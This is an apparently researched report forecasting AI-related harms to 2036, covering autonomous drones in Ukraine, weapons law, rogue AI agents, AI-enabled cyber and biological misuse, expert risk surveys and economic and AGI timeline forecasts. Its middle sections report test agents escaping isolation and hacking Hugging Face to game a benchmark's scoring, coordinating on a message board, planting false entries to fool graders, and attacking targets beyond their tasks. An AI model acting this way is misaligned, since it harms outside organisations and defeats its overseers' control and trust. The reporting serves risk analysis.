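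Yaroslav Azhnyuk, head of the Ukrainian drone software company The Fourth Law, calls swarms "completely overrated" and says people like them because they make a good science fiction story. Danylo Tsvok, director of Ukraine's military AI centre, considers swarms important but said in May 2026 that they were still in testing. Some Ukrainian analysts estimated in early 2026 that mature swarms of tens of drones were two or three years away, mainly because large groups have trouble sharing data.

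Azhnyuk takes autonomy itself seriously. He compares the race for fully autonomous weapons that can be mass-produced to the race for the atomic bomb, and he fears Russia could win it. He has a commercial interest, since his company sells autonomy for individual drones while Swarmer sells coordination. His distinction between autonomy and coordination is still useful, because a thousand drones that each find a target would transform a battle even if they never communicated.

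### Why jamming and manpower favour autonomy

A piloted drone usually fails if the enemy jams its radio signal before it reaches its target. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones did not reach their targets, partly because of jamming. Bondar estimated the same year that autonomous navigation could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%.

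Both sides also want each soldier to achieve more, and Ukraine is especially short of people. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that Ukrainian front-line units are often at only 50–60% of full strength, and that analysts put the total shortfall at 300,000.

Suppose a crew launches ten drones a day. If guidance software raises its success rate from 15% to 75%, its daily hits rise from 1.5 to 7.5, the same gain as adding four crews without the software. If the crew could also fly three drones at once, it would score 22.5 hits a day, provided it had enough drones and targets.

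None of these gains requires a weapon to choose its own target. The pressure to let weapons do so is greatest where jamming cuts a drone's link to its operators before a target comes into view. The drone can still fly to a fixed position, but a moving target may no longer be where the operators last saw it, and the drone must then find a target itself or fail.

Since 2024 both sides have also used drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Because the pilot keeps full control, these drones reduce the need for autonomy near the front. But the cable limits their range, and they do not solve the shortage of people because each drone still needs a crew.

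### Costs, countermeasures and mistakes

Drones could spread much further by 2036 because they are cheap. An FPV drone costs several hundred dollars, and Ukraine said it could build about 4 million drones in 2025. Rzeczpospolita puts the price of the computer in the Zaporizhzhia case at a few hundred dollars. A computer like that might double the cost of a small drone, but if it made the drone five times as likely to hit, each hit would cost less.

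Cheap attack drones can also exhaust expensive defences. A long-range drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a missile for the American Patriot air defence system costs about $4 million. At $40,000 each, 500 drones would cost $20 million, and shooting them down with one missile each would cost $2 billion. Ukraine now uses small interceptor drones as well. If these cost $5,000 each and it took two to stop each attacker, the same defence would cost $5 million.

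Attackers are adapting too, with jet-powered drones that are harder to catch than propeller-driven ones. Kryzhanivska reports that a Ukrainian laser called Blysk has shot down a jet-powered drone. Each laser shot costs very little, but a laser can engage only one target at a time and works poorly in fog or cloud.

Large attacks can overwhelm any of these defences. Suppose a city can engage up to 100 drones in one attack and stops 90% of those. Ten get through if the enemy sends 100, but 310 get through if it sends 400. Coordinated swarms would make such attacks easier to organise, though defenders could also build more interceptors and automate them.

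Recognition software can also mistake civilian vehicles for military ones, so a weapon that is fairly accurate at the front could be indiscriminate in a city, where more of the vehicles are civilian. Suppose the software recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones. On a stretch of front with ten military vehicles for every civilian one, only about one attack in 500 would be a mistake. On a road with 50 civilian vehicles for every military one, more than half the attacks would be mistakes.

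People under attack will also try to fool the software. *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* reports that residents of Zaporizhzhia hang plastic sheets at an angle over gas tanks so that drones will not recognise the tanks' shape. The article quotes the Austrian colonel Markus Reisner, who points out that a human pilot can hesitate at the last moment. Recognition software responds to a pattern regardless of who is standing nearby.

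### Could autonomous weapons dominate a war by 2036?

By the threshold set earlier, autonomous weapons dominate a major war if they cause most of its deaths over a full year. If drones of all kinds caused 75% of the deaths, drones that chose their own targets would have to cause two-thirds of those. Nobody knows what share of drone deaths they cause now. If it were 1%, it would have to double about six times by the start of 2036, or once every 18 months.

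Armies can adopt new weapons within a few years. First-person-view (FPV) drones were rare in combat when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and within about three years small drones were causing most casualties in the war. But an autonomous weapon has to outperform drones that steer themselves over the final approach to a target chosen by a human. These drones already overcome much of the jamming problem. Past military forecasts were also less accurate for weapons and vehicles than for sensing and command systems, and autonomous drones combine all of these.

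Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, expects faster change, warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). Software that recommends where to attack could fit that description even if people still approved each strike, so his forecast could come true without autonomous weapons causing many deaths.

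There must also be a major war before the end of 2036. If Russia and Ukraine stopped fighting, both would lose their main testing ground. A war over Taiwan would suit autonomous weapons better than the war in Ukraine does, because much of the fighting would be at sea, with heavy jamming and fewer civilians. Armies will probably use autonomous weapons widely by 2036, but these weapons are less likely than not to cause most of the deaths in a major war by then.

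Drones can cause most casualties in a war without deciding its outcome. In Ukraine they have mainly helped defenders, who can see attackers coming and strike from a safe distance. Livingstone reports that in some sectors no more than 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Fedorov put Russian losses in the Donetsk region at 156 soldiers per square kilometre and said that above 200, further advance would become impossible. These are one side's figures, but they are consistent with how little territory Russia has gained. Swarms could shift the advantage to attackers by letting them concentrate firepower quickly, although troops would still have to occupy the ground.

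### Use by small groups

Armed groups began using drones long before the recent advances in AI. The Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017. The Houthis, an Iran-backed Yemeni movement, attacked merchant ships with long-range drones from late 2023. Both groups controlled territory, which made it easier to build and test weapons. Autonomy would reduce the need for trained pilots and make jamming less effective at protecting public places.

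Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that small autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because one person could launch as many as they could afford. Without autonomy, each drone needs its own pilot, which limits the size of an attack. Production and transport would still limit an autonomous attack. If one drone in three killed someone, a million deaths would take 3 million drones, close to Ukraine's annual output. A small group could not make that many in secret, though it could kill dozens of people with far fewer.

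### Does cheaper attack make war likelier?

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars happen at all. Fighting kills people and destroys property, so there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to war. One reason they may not find it is that they disagree about who would win.

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. Country A thinks it has a 65% chance of winning a war, while country B puts A's chance at 55%. If a war would cost each side 10, A will accept any settlement worth at least 55, and B will concede up to 65, so they can agree. If drones reduce the cost to 3 each, A wants at least 62 and B offers at most 58. No settlement satisfies both, even though their estimates of A's chances have not changed.

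Autonomous weapons could widen that disagreement, since a rival's software is harder to assess than the number of its tanks. These weapons could also reward surprise attacks. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in lorries and used them to damage bombers at several air bases. A country that fears losing its air force this way has a reason to strike first.

When drones favour defenders, they may deter invasion by increasing the attacker's losses. A war fought with cheap weapons can still cause enormous losses, as it has for Russia and Ukraine. Leaders may also find it easier to hold back when they have lost only a machine. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

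The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found a similar pattern in war games. Players were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft on risky missions, but they responded with more restraint when an enemy shot a drone down. This suggests drones may cause more small clashes without more full-scale wars.

Autonomy could remove some of that restraint. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, has warned of a "flash war", in which opposing systems react to each other too quickly for people to intervene. He compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. No such war has happened. Governments could reduce the risk by requiring human approval before a system returns fire across a border.

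The evidence that drones have changed how countries fight is much stronger than the evidence that they make war more likely. Drones may also make wars last longer, since they have helped Ukraine keep fighting despite a severe shortage of soldiers.

### The law on autonomous weapons

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish between military targets and civilians, and may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. No treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets.

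Countries have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations agreement with 128 member states. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Before its review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted countries to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026.

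The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker agreement. A group of government experts has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak wording to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) also names Israel.

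The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It wants countries to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A drone that targets propane tanks might fall outside the ban on targeting people, even though people often stand near the tanks.

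Most countries want to go further than the convention allows. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. They could draft a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines did. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise have little effect on the armies most likely to use them.

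National rules differ in how much human control they require. McAuliffe writes that Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify targets in the final stages. Russian officials also speak of human control, but they stress the ability to limit a system or switch it off and do not insist that a person check each target before a strike.

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

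The Pentagon has also resisted suppliers' limits on how it uses their AI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let it use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current AI was not reliable enough. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and it then declared the company a supply-chain risk.

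## AI systems out of control, and misuse by people

Armies build autonomous weapons deliberately, but AI could also cause harm if a system acts against its operators' instructions, or if people use it for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. Any of these could reach the threshold for severe harm (1 million deaths or $100 billion of damage). Each needs its own estimate because the evidence and the defences differ.

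### What would have to go wrong

A disaster on that scale requires five conditions to hold together.

| Condition | AI acts against instructions | People use AI for cyberattacks | People use AI for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | It can run a long operation without human help | It can break into many important systems | It can get someone through difficult laboratory work |
| Access | It reaches computers that its developer does not control | Attackers have a capable model without effective limits | Attackers have such a model, plus materials and equipment |
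| Goal | It pursues something its operators do not want | Attackers want mass disruption, or cause it by mistake | Attackers want to kill indiscriminately |
| Failed safeguards | Monitoring misses it, or people react too late | Owners leave weaknesses unrepaired | The model, the suppliers and the police all fail to stop them |
| Failed recovery | Nobody can shut down every copy | Essential services stay down for weeks | The disease spreads faster than people can contain it |

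The five conditions are linked, since a system that can run a long operation by itself is probably also better at getting past safeguards. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the chance of each condition assuming that the earlier ones hold. If the conditions were instead independent, with a 50% chance each, all five would hold about 3% of the time.

The risk of disaster also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a chance *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1 in 10,000, that is about 1% for 100 attempts and 63% for 10,000. In practice the risk would rise more slowly, because defenders learn from the attempts they notice.

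### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether AI agents can exploit flaws in software. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but some got around both restrictions. Most of these agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution.

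Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, their main purpose was to learn how the test was scored so that they could get credit for tasks they had not really solved.

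The attack gained the agents nothing. Many already had the right answers, but wrongly inferred from a published paper that the scoring software would also check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version did not check this.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. In the following days, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

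Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. That is only partly reassuring, because a system can do serious damage while pursuing a trivial goal. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and a few refused to take part. But of the 533 agents active on the shared message board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined the attack.

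Safeguards failed partly because OpenAI had not applied them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' reasoning but did not run it on this test, and later found that the software would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. It also found that giving the models the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

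Recovery was slow but successful. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and three days after Hugging Face had made it public. Staff then stopped the tests and locked away the main model. The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can take unauthorised action against a real company. In a lasting loss of control, by contrast, agents would keep running despite serious efforts to stop them.

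The independent investigation was limited. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine whether the agents would have caused worse harm in other circumstances. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, although that model had carried out roughly 5% of the attack. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries, which agents had planted as small tests of ways to mislead the scoring software.

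### Other incidents in 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were meant to be doing a standard security exercise, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

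Three organisations in 141,000 runs is one for every 47,000 runs. But this rate is weak evidence of how often agents with internet access would misbehave, because some of those runs may not have had it.

In October, Artex, an AI hacking tool, broke into the American software company WorkOS while a security researcher, rather than a large laboratory, was testing it. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that the tool copied customers' contact details and parts of their conversations with staff. WorkOS did not notice for five days, by which time the copying had finished. The researcher called the break-in an accident and said they had deleted the data. WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed that the researcher's tool was responsible, but how it left the test environment is still not public.

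California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. Its complaint mentions the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Australian government websites. The state also alleges that on 20 September, OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes but let the training run continue for two more hours. No court has tested these claims, and losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that it carried out a successful attack. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a far higher count, with OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

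A few months before the Hugging Face attack, METR examined the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the chance of something more lasting. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that they plausibly could have started a minimal one. But according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR did not think such a deployment would survive a serious investigation, because the agents lacked the necessary judgement and reliability. The July attack fits that assessment well, since it lasted for days while nobody at OpenAI recognised it and ended soon after somebody did.

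### The outages of November 2026

Several large technical failures in one week of November led many people to suspect AI. Microsoft's email service failed on 11 November. On 13 November a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped takeoffs across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase's customers had trouble with payments on 16 November. Nobody has produced evidence that hackers or AI agents caused any of these failures.

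The explanations for the outages so far are ordinary technical faults. The FAA's head blamed a badly installed router and a flaw in a fibre-optic line, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* notes that this finding is preliminary. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Microsoft found a defect in an earlier network fix and said that neither AI nor agents caused its outage, according to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

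Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin encouraged the speculation by repeating an unnamed contact's theory that superintelligence was responsible. He also said he was 98% certain the failures were not cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

Major outages were not unusually frequent either. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that the monitoring service Downdetector received nearly 6 million American complaints in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But it recorded only three major outages in 30 days, when five is typical.

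AI may still have played an indirect part in some failures. AI tools have been finding serious flaws in widely used software, and organisations are hurrying to repair them. When a classified network at the National Security Agency failed on 17 November, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed repairs to PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped find the flaws that made those repairs urgent.

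### Cyberattacks by people

American officials suspect hackers linked to China of using Artex, the tool in the WorkOS accident, for espionage against several US government agencies, breaching networks used by the CIA and the FBI among others, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. China denies the accusation. A Chinese engineer had released Artex a few months earlier to help organisations test their defences. The US government's cybersecurity agency says attackers increasingly use such tools, and that the tools make intrusions faster and larger, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*.

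Controlled tests give a better idea of what the best models can do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture completely, which it estimates would take a skilled person about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

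At that success rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Real networks should be harder to attack, because the simulation had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. A poorly defended company's network might not be much harder than the simulation, but a power company's or a bank's should be.

In September the institute also reported on pre-release testing of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's restrictions on cyber requests switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. More capable models may therefore be more likely to exceed their instructions, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

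A cyberattack that caused $100 billion in damage would cost about ten times the White House's estimate for NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine in 2017 that spread around the world. NotPetya is often called the most costly cyberattack so far. The United States produces about $82 billion a day, so an attack that stopped a tenth of its economy for 12 days would cause close to $100 billion in lost output. The total would be lower because some firms would later make up the lost work. To cause this much damage, attackers would have to hit services that many others depend on and keep them from recovering.

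Few attackers have a reason to go that far. Criminals usually want payment, and governments fear retaliation or need the same networks themselves. But the NotPetya attack spread far beyond its target, and AI agents that choose their own next steps could make such mistakes more common.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Hugging Face attack makes such coordination plausible, but those agents reached only a few organisations and could not resist a shutdown. His 12 months end in September 2027, when people will be able to check whether any system has come close.

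AI also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them. A repair protects a system only after the owner installs it, which can take years in hospitals and factories. Attackers will probably have the advantage for at least part of the coming decade, especially against old equipment.

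### Biological weapons

A biological attack is the most likely way for misuse to kill more than a million people, because a disease can spread without further effort by the attacker. But such an attack requires physical skills that a chatbot can describe but not perform. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. It then turned to sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

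AI systems do well on written tests. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on a difficult test of practical virology, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. But the test does not measure whether a beginner could use the answers.

A randomised trial tested whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience carry out tasks similar to some of those involved in making a virus. The 153 participants had eight weeks. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%).

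The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher. At the upper end, AI would have nearly doubled the success rate. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, or about how much AI helps people who already have training.

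In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, asked experts to estimate the yearly chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on the written test, which o3 already appeared to do. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models better and governments required suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

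Over ten years, a yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3%, and 1.5% to about 14%. Neither figure estimates the risk of severe harm from AI as defined here, because the death toll in the question is a tenth of the threshold and AI would not be a main cause of every such epidemic. The experts also linked the higher risk to a written test, and the laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that link. Their answers still suggest that ordinary precautions could remove most of the added risk.

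### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Most surveys ask about much worse outcomes over much longer periods. The table gives median answers from AI researchers surveyed in 2023 and from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

| Question | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no date | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
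| Chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" has the same result, with no date | AI researchers, 2023 | 10% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
| The same | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | 3% |
| The same | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |

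The two answers from 2023 contradict each other. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. A different group of researchers answered each question, and naming a specific danger may have made it seem more likely. A change in wording can evidently double the median, so small differences between surveys mean little.

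None of these questions ends in 2036. If the risk of losing 10% of humanity were the same every year until 2100, the experts' 12% would be about 1.6% per decade and the superforecasters' 2.1% would be about 0.3%. The risk probably varies from year to year, because much of it depends on when very capable systems arrive. Losing 10% of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths. Severe harm has a far lower threshold, so it must be more likely over the same period.

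The tournament's 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various global risks first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams for months, with prizes for good arguments. The organisers had hoped that debate would bring the two groups closer together, but their estimates of the danger from AI hardly converged. People who worried a lot about AI and people who did not made similar forecasts about its progress over the next few years, so early results were unlikely to prove either side wrong. The make-up of the groups may also explain part of the gap, because people who fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers, and superforecasters may know less about the technology.

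In 2023 the institute brought 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics together for eight weeks. By the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. Each side could explain the other's case, so misunderstanding was not the main reason for the gap. The sceptics argued that threats to the whole species have been rare and that societies usually change slowly, and they wanted strong evidence before departing far from that pattern. The worried participants thought that systems more capable than people would be so new that this history was a poor guide.

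The organisers also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. The best one was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that answer would have closed only a small part of the gap. METR's 2026 assessment is closely related to this question but doesn't settle it, because it found that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment but probably not keep it going.

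## What expert panels and forecasters predict, and how well they have done

Economists disagree more about what very capable AI systems would do than about how fast AI will improve, as do the two sides in the catastrophe debate. Most economists expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030, but few expect the economy to change nearly as much.

### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) carried out a detailed survey for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. They described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

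- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid: AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

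AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people are today. The descriptions did not cover adoption, so respondents could expect rapid progress and still think that laws or habits would delay the use of AI.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They therefore put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61%, compared with 62% for the AI specialists, 59% for the public and 55% for the superforecasters.

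Respondents then made two sets of forecasts for the American economy, one reflecting everything they expected and one assuming rapid progress. The table gives the median answers. Participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | If progress is rapid | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | If progress is rapid | Participation, 2050 | If progress is rapid |
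|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60% | 57.7% |

Most official and private forecasts of annual economic growth for 2025–2029 are close to 2%, so the economists are slightly more optimistic than most forecasters. But their median forecast for the late 2040s, even assuming rapid AI progress, is below the 4.1% a year that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. No group's median is close to 30%.

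The forecasts for jobs are more dramatic. Karger and colleagues estimate that there would be about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050 with rapid progress than with slow progress. Yet the economists put unemployment at only 6% in the rapid scenario. Both can be true because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate would leave out much of the job loss.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, lists the economists' reasons for expecting modest growth. Many pointed out that electricity and computers took a long time to raise growth. Others expected ageing populations, trade wars or shortages of energy and chips to offset part of the gain from AI.

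These are good reasons to doubt explosive growth by 2030. They are less convincing for 2050, because the rapid scenario includes robots that can work in any factory, and growth models predict acceleration under similar conditions. For growth to be 3.5% two decades later, adoption would have to stay slow for a very long time, or AI would have to remain unable to do some essential work. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical figures shown prominently in the survey.

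There is a lot of uncertainty around these medians. The economists' typical 80% range for economic growth in the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, ran from 1% to 7%. Their range for labor force participation in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%. At 45.5%, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

### What the economists disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. They used a standard identity:

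total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages.

They then divided each part into uncertainty (how unsure each economist was) and disagreement (how far the economists differed). They had full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast, so they worked out the slow and moderate scenarios as a single group.

| Source of variance among economists | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
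|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 79% | 75% | 57% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The economists therefore disagree far more about what capable AI would do than about when it will come. But most of the variance in their growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI, rather than from disagreement between economists.

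Timing explains only a small share of the economists' disagreement partly because they think it matters little to growth. Their median growth forecast for 2030 is about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it. The middle half of them put the chance of rapid progress between 7% and 20%. Raising that chance from 7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to expected growth, while the middle half of their overall growth forecasts run from 2% to 3%. If they expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the same disagreement about timing would change the forecast by nearly 4 points. Cunningham could therefore still be right about people who expect very large effects.

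The scenarios are also broad. Two economists who both assume rapid progress may picture AI with different abilities, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because most respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in mental work than in robotics.

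### Dates for AGI

The forecasts below use such different definitions that their dates should not be averaged. Each date is a median, which means the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The forecast dates from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, are as of July 2026.

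In his April update, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, predicted when an "automated coder" would arrive. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write AI 2027, gives his forecast in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats a top-10% professional at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
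| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2098 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a conversation test and two written tests, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | One system passes a long conversation test and harder written tests, and assembles a complicated model car | October 2032 |
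| Kokotajlo | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | The same | Mid-2030 |
| Alexander | AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of office jobs | 2034 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that condition, experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039, and the even-odds date moves from 2050 to the late 2050s. The overall chance by the end of 2036 must be somewhat lower than 20%.

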